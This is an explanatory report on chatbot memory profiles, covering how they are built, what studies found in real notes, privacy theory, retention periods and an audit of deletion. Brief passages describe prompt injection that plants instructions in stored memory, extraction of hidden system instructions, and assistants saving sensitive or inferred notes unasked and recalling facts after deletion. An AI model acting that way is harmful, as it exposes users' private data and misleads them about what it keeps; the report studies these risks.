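# Encrypted long-term user profiles in conversational AI: privacy, retention, consent and user autonomy

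## How a chatbot builds and uses a stored profile of its user

A long-term user profile is everything a chatbot service keeps about a person to shape later conversations. It can be as little as a first name and a preference for short answers, but it can also include an illness, a broken marriage or the size of a debt, since people tell chatbots about these too. The company that runs the chatbot normally stores the profile on its own servers and commonly encrypts the stored copy, so that nobody can read it without a secret key. The service still has to decrypt the profile whenever it uses it, so encryption only partly protects the person's privacy. Other concerns are what the profile contains, how long it is kept, whether the person agreed to it and how it affects their choices.

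According to *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025), OpenAI launched a first version of memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, as a log of notes that users could review and edit, and extended it to all of a user's past conversations in April 2025. Google added memory to its Gemini assistant in February 2025, xAI followed in April, and Anthropic's Claude gained recall of past conversations that August.

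Lena, an invented user living in the European Union, spends eight months asking one assistant for recipes that suit her ulcerative colitis (a chronic inflammation of the large bowel), help with a letter to her estranged husband, a plan to pay off a 9,000 euro debt, and advice on a job hunt. By the eighth month the service has a fairly good profile of her, though she has never filled in a form about herself.

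### Why the model itself retains nothing

A large language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which the developer sets during training. These stay fixed while people use the model, so nothing Lena types changes them. In *Training is not the same as chatting*, the programmer Willison (2024) suspected that one of the most common misconceptions about these models is that they learn from their chats. He found the mistake understandable, because people do learn from conversations.

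Even within a single conversation, the model keeps no record of the previous message. In the basic setup described by Ronacher (2025), the application resends the entire conversation with every new turn. If each turn adds 500 words, the tenth request carries 5,000 words, and the ten requests together carry 27,500. Each request grows linearly, so the total grows with the square of the number of turns. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) describes the model as being handed its notes again and again, and cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the model's lack of memory to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories.

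Anything that carries over from Lena's recipes in the spring to her job hunt in the autumn has to reach the model as text in its input, just as her question does. That input has a maximum size, called the context window. Gemini 3 could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, but *Building Personal Intelligence*, a Google report (Venkatachary, 2026), estimates that one person's emails and photos contain many times that amount. The system therefore has to select which information to give the model.

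### The memory cycle

The software around the model does the choosing, in a cycle of five steps: select, store, retrieve, insert and, sometimes, delete.

*Memoria* (Sarin, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of how a system selects what to store. It describes a memory layer that developers can add to any chat model. After each reply, the layer saves both messages word for word. A language model then extracts "triplets" from the user's message only, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Lena, has, ulcerative colitis". Another call to the model writes or updates a summary of the session.

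Commercial services time this step differently. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves notes during the chat, while the older version, which some business customers still have, rewrites a summary every 24 hours. ChatGPT's newer system, which OpenAI announced in *Dreaming* in June 2026, builds its notes in the background from the chat history. The technology site Thurrott reported that OpenAI made the change because the old saved notes went stale, relied on users to update them and sometimes contradicted one another.

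Stored profiles can also contain mistakes. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks where to buy a sponge cake for a friend. A system that draws inferences too readily records that the user no longer has the allergy, and uses this in every later restaurant recommendation.

Memoria stores each triplet both as a plain database row and as an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, so that a search about dinner can find a note about diet. It stores the embedding with the date, the user's name and the original sentence. One remark by Lena about her bowel therefore ends up in at least four places: the raw message, the triplet, the embedding entry and the session summary. The last three are derived data, meaning data the service made from the conversation.

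Retrieval can be very simple. Researchers who got assistants to reveal their hidden instructions found signs that the services usually load one fixed set of notes at the start of each conversation, without searching. Memoria searches for the triplets closest in meaning to the new question and gives them weights that decay exponentially with age, so a recent statement outranks an older one that contradicts it. Google's method, which Venkatachary calls "context packing", selects relevant personal data and condenses it to fit the model's input.

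Then comes insertion, which Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write as

p = [M ∥ q]

where M is the set of notes about the user, q is the new question, and ∥ joins the two texts end to end. The model produces its answer y from p alone, y ~ f(· | p): f is the model with its fixed parameters, and the sign ~ means that the answer is one draw from a range of more and less probable answers. In the simplest design M contains every note. When Lena asks how to explain a gap in her CV, the question arrives with her colitis and her debt attached.

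Irrelevant notes in a stored profile can distort a chatbot's answer. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models 200 test cases in which notes from one part of a person's life had no bearing on a question about another, and the notes affected the median model's answers in 53% of cases. The team had searched for cases likely to cause this error, so the figure does not estimate how often it happens in daily use.

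Removing information from a stored profile usually takes more than one deletion. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a user who wants to remove a saved note should delete the note, the chat in which the information first appeared, and any file or connected account that still contains it. Claude's notes also remain after the chats they came from are deleted, unless the user removes them separately.

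### Three sources of memory, and training

A saved memory is a short note about the user, which the user can usually see and delete. The software might write one when Lena types "remember that I can't eat seeds", or it might do so unprompted. ChatGPT stores these notes separately from the chat history.

Chat-history memory is information that the service draws from past conversations by search or summary, often without showing users a list. ChatGPT's version changes as the system revises what seems useful, and OpenAI warns that the summary it shows users may omit details the assistant can still use. Claude combines features of both kinds of memory. It writes notes automatically from ordinary chats, but lists them all by topic and lets users edit each one. On paid plans, it can also search old conversations, and it links to the chat it used.

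An assistant can also use data from connected accounts, which never passed through a conversation. If Lena links her email, the assistant can draw on text other people wrote, such as a pharmacy receipt or a message from her husband's lawyer. Google offers this for Gmail, Google Photos, Search and YouTube. Venkatachary concedes that the system sometimes attributes one person's tastes to another, so someone who buys heavy metal tickets for a brother may start getting concert tips. Microsoft uses activity on its Bing search engine, Edge browser and MSN news site to shape Copilot's answers, and it also uses Copilot chats to shape what Bing and MSN show.

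Training differs from all three. Developers who train on chats use them, along with much other text, to adjust the parameters of a future model that serves everyone. Memory leaves the parameters unchanged and adds notes about one person to that person's own conversations. A provider may use the same sentence for both purposes or only one. According to Microsoft's instructions for an older version of Copilot, users can refuse training and keep personalization. ChatGPT also has a separate training setting, "Improve the model for everyone". While it is on, OpenAI may train on remembered information as well as chats.

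Google ties memory and training more closely. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Gemini's memory draws on saved chat activity, and the setting that saves new chats also permits training on them. Venkatachary states that Google does not train directly on a user's Gmail inbox but does train on the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" used to help answer the user's requests. A sentence from Lena's inbox could reach the training data in this way.

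### Which assistants remember by default

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all have memory now, and it is on by default for most people. Anthropic turns it on by default for individual users, free and paying, and off for organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans. Ireri reports that when OpenAI extended memory to free users, it turned the feature on automatically except in the EU. OpenAI's memory settings still vary by plan and region.

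Gemini's recall of past chats reached free users everywhere except Europe in February 2026, 9to5Google (2026) reported. It later came to Europe, where it is on by default according to The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe*, although Google names the user's consent as its legal basis for Memory in the EU and the UK. Linking Gmail or Photos for personalization is a separate choice and is off by default. In the workplace version of Microsoft's Copilot, the control that permits memory is on by default. *Enable or Disable Copilot Personalization and Memory*, a user-forum guide and therefore weaker evidence, gives the same default for the consumer app.

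### Lena's six entries

After eight months, an assistant with saved memory might hold this about Lena:

1. Has ulcerative colitis; avoids seeds, raw vegetables and alcohol.
2. Lives apart from her husband; is writing him a letter and wants to avoid a quarrel.
3. Owes 9,000 euros; plans to repay 250 euros a month for three years.
4. Is looking for a new job; has not told her current employer.
5. Prefers short, plain answers without encouragement.
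6. Is probably depressed.

Lena told the assistant the first five things in some form. The software inferred the sixth from the times of her messages, many sent around three in the morning, and from some bleak sentences in drafts of the letter. The inference may be right, but colitis also wakes people at night, and a letter to an estranged husband is seldom cheerful. The software stores this guess in the same form as the facts above it, and the model receives all six lines that way.

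The weakness of Entry 2 is that it can become outdated. Venkatachary lists missed life changes among Google's known problems and gives the example of an assistant that suggests an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. If Lena divorces or goes back to her husband without mentioning it, the note will be wrong and nothing in the cycle will correct it.

Not every assistant would keep the whole list. By default, Anthropic bars Claude from saving health and similar sensitive subjects, which would rule out entries 1 and 6 unless Lena opted in. Anthropic also bars a few kinds of data outright, including financial account numbers, but entry 3 could stay because it records a debt, not an account number. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT's memory can include sensitive information they share, and Google tells them that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats.

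### Who might gain access

Six parties could come to see Lena's profile or benefit from it, and each would get there by a different road.

- The provider and its staff are closest. Google has human reviewers, some of them at outside firms, check a subset of Gemini chats, and keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years. It detaches chats from the user's account before sending them to those firms. Detaching the account does not remove what Lena wrote in the chat, which may identify her by itself.
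- A thief could break into the provider's storage or steal Lena's password. Loomba and Leong point to a subtler attack, in which someone hides an instruction in a document or web page and the assistant stores it as though it were legitimate.
- A court or public authority can demand the data. Google states that it processes Gemini data to meet legal requirements and enforceable government requests. If Lena's separation becomes a lawsuit, her husband's lawyer has a reason to ask for entries 2, 3 and 6.
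- An advertiser may profit from the profile without seeing it. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, memory and past chats can help choose the ads on its cheaper plans when ad personalization is on, while advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks. OpenAI does not at first offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area, which covers Lena. Microsoft may also use saved memories to tailor ads in Copilot.
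- Another person with Lena's unlocked phone needs no technical skill. In Gemini, the question "What do you know about me?" brings up the memory summary.
- A third party to whom the assistant writes can receive pieces of the profile in the course of a task. Google warns that Gemini shares necessary information with other services when it carries out a request, that this may include details the user finds sensitive, and that it can share data unexpectedly by mistake. An assistant that emails a recruiter for Lena has entry 4 in front of it, which it needs, and entry 1, which the recruiter should never see.

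## What the profiles contain and when that is a privacy harm

Lena is invented, but researchers have read several thousand real notes of the kind an assistant would keep about her. The notes in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) came from the chat histories of 80 ChatGPT users, whom the team recruited on the paid-research platform Prolific. Each user had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. They obtained their histories under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and donated them to the team.

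ChatGPT saved a note by calling an internal program, "bio", which returned the same stock phrase each time. The team searched the files for that phrase, then found the note and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 notes from 65 of the 80 people, about 32 each. The total would include notes that users later deleted from memory, because the traces are in the chat logs.

### What the 2,050 notes held

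The team searched the users' messages for terms such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget" to see who had asked for a note. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every note using the GDPR's definitions of personal data and special category data (health, religion, sexual orientation and other data that the law protects more strictly). GPT-4o also marked psychological content, meaning any mention of what a person wants, intends, feels, believes, knows or perceives.

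| | Share of the 2,050 notes | Share of the 65 people with at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User asked for the note | 4% | 38% |
| Personal data | 28% | 91% |
| Special category data | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological content | 52% | 97% |

The right-hand column matters more for privacy. Only one note in fourteen held special category data, but more than half of the people had at least one such note, and 35% had a note about their health. OpenAI's help page stated in January 2026 that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless a user asked. The team's keyword search found 84 requests to remember something, but there were 151 special category notes. Even if every request had concerned sensitive data, at least 67 of those notes would have been saved without a request.

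Some of the psychological notes are intimate. One recorded that a user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family, and another that a user feared failure in career decisions. But 73% of the psychological notes recorded a desire, and the team's definition of desire includes ordinary preferences, so Lena's entry 5 (short answers, no encouragement) counts as psychological content just as entry 6 (probably depressed) does. Emotions appeared in 153 notes, about 7% of the total, which is probably a better guide to how often ChatGPT recorded something intimate about a person's state of mind.

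### How far to trust the numbers

The GDPR labels are the weakest part. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English notes by hand, and they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. That is poor agreement, because if the 28% and 7% in the table were right, a labeller that always answered "no" would have been correct for 72% and 93% of the notes. The GDPR also counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, and a note in Lena's account relates to Lena whatever it contains. The 28% is therefore better read as the share of notes whose own text includes a name, job or other identifying detail. GPT-4o and the human labellers agreed more often on the psychological labels, at 93%.

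The keyword search would miss a request to remember such as "From now on, call me Jo", which contains none of the listed terms, and would wrongly count "how do I save this file?", which contains one. The listed terms are English, but 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. A second research team, whose study is discussed below, used trigger words in several languages and allowed for misspellings, and still found requests behind fewer than 5% of notes. The true share of notes that users requested may be somewhat higher than 4%, but it is very unlikely to be large.

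Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the notes had a direct basis in what the user said, but the figure is actually the average share of a note's words that also occur somewhere in the user's history, including earlier notes. The share falls to 47% when notes are compared only with the message that triggered them. Word overlap is also a crude test of accuracy. If Lena had written "my sister has ulcerative colitis", the note "Lena has ulcerative colitis" would have scored very well.

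A better measure is GPT-4o's rating of whether each note followed from the user's history. It rated 77% of notes as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The last two groups total roughly 185 notes, or nearly three per person. GPT-4o rated some of these wrongly because it could not see files that users had uploaded. Others are guesses, such as a note that a user likes Nirvana, based on a request for similar bands.

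The sample is small, mostly male and made up of regular users from Europe and the United States. It also covers only ChatGPT's saved memories, under a system that OpenAI has since replaced as the default. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of five assistants, found that users can see only a fraction of what such products store.

### A tool that rewords questions

The team also built a tool, Attribution Shield, that could warn users before ChatGPT makes a note about them. It runs on open models, which a user or an institution can host without OpenAI. Given a message, the tool predicts the note ChatGPT would make and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The researchers tested one version that they trained further on about 87 examples from five users, and another that had ten examples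 in its prompt. They judged 78% of the first version's predicted notes and 84% of the second's to be very similar to ChatGPT's real ones. They also used the tool to estimate that, if ChatGPT had made a note from every message, the share of notes with sensitive content would have risen from 28% to between 32% and 35%.

They tested the rewording on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged the new wording less revealing in 94% of cases for the further-trained version and 100% for the prompted one. The effect on the answers is less clear. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning as ChatGPT's original answer, answers to the user's own message, sent without the earlier conversation, scored 0.79, and answers to the rewordings scored 0.57 and 0.63. The team calls these scores comparable, which seems generous, though its own readers found the answers still useful in about nine cases out of ten.

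The test did not check whether ChatGPT would still save a note after the rewording, which is the step that matters most to a user. The tool also hides who has the problem but leaves the problem itself visible. If Lena asked every week for eight months what a person with ulcerative colitis can cook, any system that reads her past chats could work out why she was asking.

### Health in conversations and in memories

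*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) compares the notes with the conversations they came from. It uses 179,057 ChatGPT conversations, which 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated in February 2026, and 7,051 notes from 766 of those people. To keep the data private, the researchers ran an open model themselves, and used it to label each item with a type of health information and a privacy risk from 1 (no personal health data) to 5.

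The model flagged health information in 21% of conversations and 41% of notes, but the higher rate in notes is weak evidence that memory concentrates health data. In 62% of the flagged notes, the "health information" was an age, a gender or a job. The model's health labels also conflict with its risk scores. It gave 82% of notes a score of 1, which means no health data, yet at least 1,600 of those notes also had a health label. Based on the scores alone, 18% of notes and 21% of conversations had health content.

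The two highest risk scores, which cover named hospitals and doctors, patient numbers and stigmatised conditions such as addiction, applied to 3.63% of notes and 3.62% of conversations. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in notes. These counts do not show memory selectively turning passing symptoms into permanent traits, which is how Zaman and Hoque describe it in their abstract.

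Even so, a fact can have more effect in a note than in a conversation, because the note is used in later conversations. One of the study's examples, with details altered to protect the person, records that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough". The user had described a current complaint, but the note gives no end date for the cough. Another example combines a family farm, an age of 52 and a rehabilitation programme for severe depression. In a rural district, those details could be enough to identify one person without a name.

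The labelling rules probably make some of these counts too high and others too low. The researchers told the model to assume that any symptom or drug a user mentions is the user's own unless the user says otherwise, so the model may record a mother's tablets as belonging to the child who asked about them. They also removed names and locations from the chats beforehand, which would hide some of the most identifying details. Human checkers accepted the model's labels in 188 of 200 cases. Only nine participants were 55 or older, so the study provides almost no evidence about the age group with the most illness to discuss.

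### Secrecy, control and appropriate flow

None of this is a wrong yet. Lena typed some form of five of her six entries herself, and got recipes and a repayment plan in return. Whether the profile can still harm her privacy depends on what privacy is, and there are three main answers.

The simplest definition is that privacy is secrecy, or more loosely a limit on access. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, quote the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, who defines privacy as a limit on the access others have to a person through information, attention or physical closeness. By this standard Lena lost some privacy when she typed the word "colitis", and she would lose more if the assistant mentioned it to a recruiter. That seems right about the recruiter but odd about the recipes. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum objects that under this definition nearly every useful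 exchange reduces privacy, so privacy always seems to conflict with something people want (Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*). Entry 6 is a harder case for this definition, because the software has uncovered a secret only if Lena is depressed, yet she would surely mind a false note at least as much as a true one.

Charles Fried, whom Shmatikov also quotes, defined privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves". Memory settings and delete buttons are based on this idea, which has the advantage of leaving room for Lena's own wishes. She may want careers advice that takes her illness into account, for instance so that she can rule out jobs with long bus journeys.

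Giving Lena control over her data protects her less well against what other people infer from it. The legal article *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* argues that machine learning can draw insights from data that looks innocuous, so nobody can anticipate which data needs protecting. Lena could decide whether to mention her debt, but she could hardly have decided what writing at three in the morning would reveal. The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog go further in an essay on Kafka, whose abstract appears on TeachPrivacy. They argue that the law cannot empower individuals when the system around them makes them powerless. Entry 2 raises a different problem because it is about both Lena and her husband, but only Lena can delete it.

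Nissenbaum's own answer is contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004). She later described the right to privacy as "a right to appropriate flow of personal information" (quoted in Bit by Bit's *Privacy*). People violate privacy when they pass on information in a way that breaks the norms of the setting where it was shared. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) gives the example of patients who accept that a doctor may share their records with a specialist but would be dismayed if the doctor sold the records to a marketing company.

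Judging a flow of information requires identifying five parameters: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition under which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. That condition might be "in confidence", "for sale", "because the law requires it" or "with the subject's consent". Consent is therefore one of many possible conditions, whereas on the control view it decides whether a flow is acceptable. When Lena asks for recipes, she is both subject and sender, the assistant is the recipient, the information is about an illness, and the condition is something like "to help me cook". If the assistant then tells a recruiter about the illness, the sender, recipient and condition all change.

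Applied to the six entries, the theory gives a more detailed verdict than the other two:

| Entry | Nearest familiar setting | A flow that fits | A flow that does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Colitis | Dietitian | Recipes, restaurant tips | Email to a recruiter |
| 2. Separation | Friend or counsellor | Later drafts of the letter | Choosing which adverts she sees |
| 3. Debt | Debt adviser | Monthly budget | Salary talks with a recruiter |
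| 4. Secret job hunt | Careers adviser | CV and interview practice | A document her employer will read |
| 5. Short answers | Almost any | Every conversation | Hard to find one |
| 6. "Probably depressed" | Doctor or therapist | A conversation she starts about her mood | Everything else |

New technology often breaks old norms, sometimes for the better, so Nissenbaum does not treat every breach as wrong. She starts with a presumption in favour of the established norm, then weighs the interests of those affected, wider values such as fairness and autonomy, and the purposes of the setting. Medical confidentiality shows why purposes matter. Patients who fear that their records will be shared may lie to doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. Similarly, if Lena expected her bowel condition to appear in her job applications, she would stop mentioning it to the assistant, which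 would then suggest recipes that make her ill.

Memory is an awkward case for the theory when no new party learns anything. Suppose the assistant brings up Lena's colitis while she works on her CV. The company already had the fact, and only Lena reads the reply. Nissenbaum defines senders and recipients by the role they act in, so one answer is that the assistant has moved from something like a dietitian to something like a careers adviser. Another is to add use as a sixth parameter, as the computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded by this idea. Adding use looks like the more natural fix for chatbots, since so much of what can go wrong happens inside one service.

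Ireri points out that friends, doctors and colleagues each know a different part of a person, and that few people know someone for a whole lifetime, which limits how much influence any one person can have. A general-purpose assistant blurs those boundaries. In 2011 Nissenbaum advised internet companies to divide the information they hold by social setting instead of by corporate ownership. The separate memory that OpenAI and Anthropic offer for individual projects is a step in that direction.

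It is harder to decide which norms apply to a chatbot. Search engines also had no obvious predecessor, so Nissenbaum looked for something with a similar purpose. She chose the library, and concluded that search records should be strictly confidential and perhaps promptly deleted. If talking to an assistant is like using a library, most of Lena's profile should not exist. If it is like seeing a therapist, notes are normal and the therapist keeps them confidential. People who accept Nissenbaum's theory could easily disagree about which comparison fits. She concedes that many new practices have no good precedent, and proposes mapping the five parameters in those cases and then directly assessing interests, values and purposes. She also concedes that established norms may simply suit the powerful.

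*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* criticizes the theory but grants that it has become a dominant one among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science. The theory can explain how someone in Lena's position keeps an interest in a fact after telling it to a trusted party.

### Harm from adding up and from guessing

Aggregation means collecting separate facts about a person in one place, where they reveal more than they did apart. In Nissenbaum's example, ten people who each glance into a shopper's cart on a different day learn very little, while one party that records all ten visits learns a good deal. She also retells Gavison's puzzle, in which a priest at a party mentions that the first person to confess to him admitted to a murder. Later a guest greets the priest and says that he was that first person. A listener who hears both remarks can infer that the guest is the murderer,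 though neither remark alone identifies him as one.

Lena's entries 2, 3 and 4 combine in a similar way. Her bank knows about the debt, a friend may know about the job hunt, and her husband knows that they live apart. Someone with all three facts knows that she has one income, owes money and wants to leave her job, and can guess that she will accept a poor offer. An employer could use that in a salary negotiation, and her husband's lawyer could use it in a settlement. Lena shared each fact freely but never chose to share the combination with anyone.

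Inference produces facts that nobody disclosed. Nissenbaum describes data as a food chain in which higher-order data is inferred from lower-order data. Target inferred from purchases which customers were pregnant, and analysts of Facebook inferred sexual orientation from people's friends. In each case the company could argue that it held the underlying data legitimately and had merely reasoned from it. By that argument, the loose rules for shopping data would also apply to a pregnancy inferred from purchases.

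Nissenbaum thinks this is backwards and that, if anything, the strict norms for pregnancy should extend to the vitamins that reveal it. For Lena, entry 6 would then fall under the norms for mental health, whatever data the software used to produce it. The service might even need to handle the times of her messages more carefully, because they can reveal her mental health.

*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) argues against the presumption that AI can infer "everything from everything", which can be used to claim that marking off some data as sensitive is pointless. The ChatGPT notes suggest that practice is some way from that extreme, since GPT-4o rated about three quarters of them as things the user had more or less said. Most of the harm in the notes from early 2026 would therefore come from aggregation and reuse, and less from inference. That could change as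 services move from single notes to summaries of whole histories. *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (Tech Policy Press) points out that language models can already derive sensitive attributes from harmless-looking text.

### The objection that users wanted to be remembered

Many people like memory, and for good reason. Lena would rather not explain her diet every time she asks about dinner. *Databuse*, a Brookings essay that Benjamin Wittes wrote more than a decade before chatbots had memory, argues that people hand over most data of this kind knowingly, for a benefit, and often on the understanding that someone will aggregate it. Finding a privacy violation in that, he writes, takes a "feat of intellectual jujitsu". Wittes would drop the word privacy for such cases and protect people against "databuse", the unjustified use of their data against their own interests.

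Much of this is right. Memory is not a harm in itself, even under contextual integrity, because a useful flow of information that fits its setting involves no loss of privacy. The worst cases on Lena's list, such as the recruiter who learns about her illness, also count as harms under Wittes's test.

It is weaker where the damage is hard to see. If entry 6 makes the assistant's answers a little more cautious, or steers her towards less demanding jobs, Lena has no tangible harm to point to, and she may never connect the answers with the note. People who want to be remembered also usually want it for a particular purpose. Lena wanted the assistant to remember her diet when it suggested food. That does not mean she wanted her diet, debts and marriage in one file, and because she rarely or never asked for a note, it is unclear what she agreed to.

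Some users want everything joined up, and contextual integrity can allow this, since the subject's consent is one of the conditions under which information may pass. But Lena can consent only to sharing things she knows are in the profile, and she did not write entry 6. She also cannot consent for her husband, who is in entry 2 and may not know that the note exists.

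## How long profiles last and what deletion removes

Lena can delete a profile entry, such as the note that she is probably depressed. How much this removes depends on how long the service keeps data, who holds it, and which copies exist. A service copies what she types for several purposes and clears the copies on different schedules, so a remark about her illness can remain for years after the chat is gone.

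### The copies one sentence leaves

Suppose that on 2 March 2026 Lena mentions her ulcerative colitis while asking what to cook that week. The diagnosis can then sit in at least six places:

- The chat, in her account history.
- A saved memory, if the software writes a note.
- Summaries and search indexes, the derived data that let later chats draw on this one.
- Safety logs, which the provider searches for misuse, along with the scores its software gives each chat.
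- Backups, the spare copies a provider keeps in case a storage system fails.
- Training data, usually without the account details, and later the parameters of any model that developers train on it.

Most of the controls act on one copy at a time. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes the assistant refer to a fact less often but doesn't delete the source. Turning memory off also leaves the chats in place, and if Lena turns it back on months later, the software can write new notes from them. Claude's "pause" setting keeps every note, and only "reset" deletes them. If Lena uploaded a letter from her clinic, ChatGPT may store it as a separate file that remains after she deletes the chat.

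Claude's newer memory also keeps its notes from a chat after the user deletes that chat. In the older version, according to Anthropic, deleting a conversation removes its contents from the memory summary within 24 hours. Users of the newer version can read the notes line by line in a list, but they have to delete a chat and its notes separately.

### Lena's diagnosis on a calendar

Lena deletes the chat on 2 November 2026, eight months after she mentioned her illness. The dates below are based on the retention periods in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's privacy notice. They are the latest dates these companies normally allow themselves, and the later ones assume that the retention period started in March 2026.

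| Date | What happens to the diagnosis |
| --- | --- |
| 2 March 2026 | All three services store the chat. ChatGPT and Gemini may use it for memory. Claude, on its current default, would save no note about health. |
| 2 November 2026 | Lena deletes the chat and it disappears from her history. A saved note in ChatGPT stays, as does one in Claude if she had allowed notes on health. |
| 2 December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic should have deleted the chat from their systems. If Lena also deleted ChatGPT's saved note on 2 November, OpenAI's log of that note should be gone too. |
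| 2 September 2027 | Gemini's default 18-month limit would have removed the chat if Lena had done nothing. |
| March 2029 | Google's three-year limit runs out for a chat that a human reviewer read. Her deletion did not affect this copy. |
| March 2031 | Anthropic's five-year limit runs out for de-identified data in its training pipeline, if Lena allowed training. |
| No date | A saved note that Lena never deletes, and the parameters of any model that developers have already trained on the chat. |

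The 30 days start when a user deletes a chat, so a chat that Lena forgets about stays in ChatGPT or Claude indefinitely. Of the three, only Gemini has a default expiry period, which users can change to 3 months, 36 months or no expiry.

OpenAI's 30-day rule also has exceptions. OpenAI may keep a chat for longer for security or legal reasons, and the rule does not cover chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account. It gives no end date for any of these. For files in business workspaces, it adds that backups may hold a deleted file for up to 30 additional days. (Providers can avoid hunting through backups by destroying the key that makes them readable, known as cryptographic erasure.)

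Feedback buttons also store a copy of the conversation, though few people would think of them as storage. Anthropic keeps data associated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for five years. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the associated conversations for up to three years, detached from the account. If a user has turned off activity saving and sends feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of that person's chats as context. With that setting off, Lena could give a soup recipe a thumbs-up and Google would also collect that morning's draft of the letter to her husband.

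If Anthropic's software flags a chat as breaking its usage rules, Anthropic keeps the chat for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven. Nothing Lena writes should trigger this, though automated flags are sometimes wrong.

### Why providers keep deleted chats for a while

There is a reasonable case against deleting requests immediately, because some misuse shows up only across many of them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this reason for requiring, from June 2026, 30 days of retention for the company's most capable models, even for most business customers whose contracts had previously allowed none. In one attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If each request is deleted immediately, each one looks like just an odd question. Anthropic states that its staff cannot read the retained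 text by default, and that a tamper-proof log records each time an approved reviewer opens it.

This justifies some delay, but not obviously 30 days. OpenAI may keep a copy of temporary chats, which users open when they do not want a record, for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google keeps its equivalent chats for 72 hours, also partly for safety. Both run very large services, so the tenfold difference looks more like a policy choice than a technical necessity.

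### Anthropic's five-year period

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic applied the 30-day period to its consumer users generally. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, extended it to five years for users who let the company train models on their chats and left it at 30 days for those who declined. Existing users had to choose in a pop-up to continue using Claude after 8 October, a deadline that Anthropic had moved from 28 September, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

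The longer period covers new chats and old ones that the user resumes. If Lena allowed training and then reopened a recipe chat from 2024 to ask one more question, the longer period would apply to that chat. Incognito chats are exempt.

If a user turns off the setting that allows training on her chats, Anthropic will not use her earlier chats in new training. The same applies to any chat she deletes. Her data stays in training runs already in progress and in finished models. Anthropic promises to remove deleted chats from its "back-end storage systems" within 30 days, but does not say whether that includes de-identified copies already in the training pipeline.

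### Testing the promises

The companies themselves reported all of these periods. *FORGETMENOT* is the first systematic attempt by outsiders to check what several assistants store and whether their delete buttons work. In June and July 2026, it tested free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika.

The auditors invented two people and gave each 83 personal facts in 11 categories, including passport numbers, diets, miscarriages and drug use. They chose rare values and unlikely combinations, so an assistant that produced one was probably drawing on memory rather than guessing. Software then typed the conversations into each product's ordinary web page.

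The auditors gave the assistants the facts in two ways. In the first, each invented person mentioned them during everyday tasks, in about 13 conversations of 10 to 14 turns, without ever asking the assistant to remember anything. In the second, the person pasted in text, such as an email, that contained the facts and a cue like "remember", then asked for a summary or a rewrite. The auditors wanted to see whether the assistant would treat the cue as a command to store the text, which the person did not want.

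They then asked for the facts back under three conditions: with all memory on, with the chats deleted but saved memory kept, and with everything deleted. Some questions were direct, following the pattern "Do you remember my blood type? If yes, tell me exactly." Others were indirect, such as a task that needed the fact, an urgent unfinished sentence to complete, or a story in which the asker claimed to be entitled to the answer. With three repetitions, the test came to about 3,800 conversations and 6 million tokens. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human labels on 99% of a 500-answer sample.

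| | Facts stored after ordinary chats | Facts in the list the user can see (ordinary chats) | Facts stored after pasted text | Direct questions answered correctly after full deletion (ordinary chats) | The same (pasted text) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 84% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Gemini | 34% | 0% | 45% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Copilot | 40% | 0% | 65% | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 47% | 0.6% | 5.0% |
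| Replika | 59% | 39% | 47% | 13.4% | 17.8% |

The first three columns give shares of the 83 facts, measured after the auditors deleted the chats but not the saved memory. A fact counted as stored if it appeared in the visible list or the assistant gave it in reply to a direct question. The last two columns give the share of individual questions that still got the right answer.

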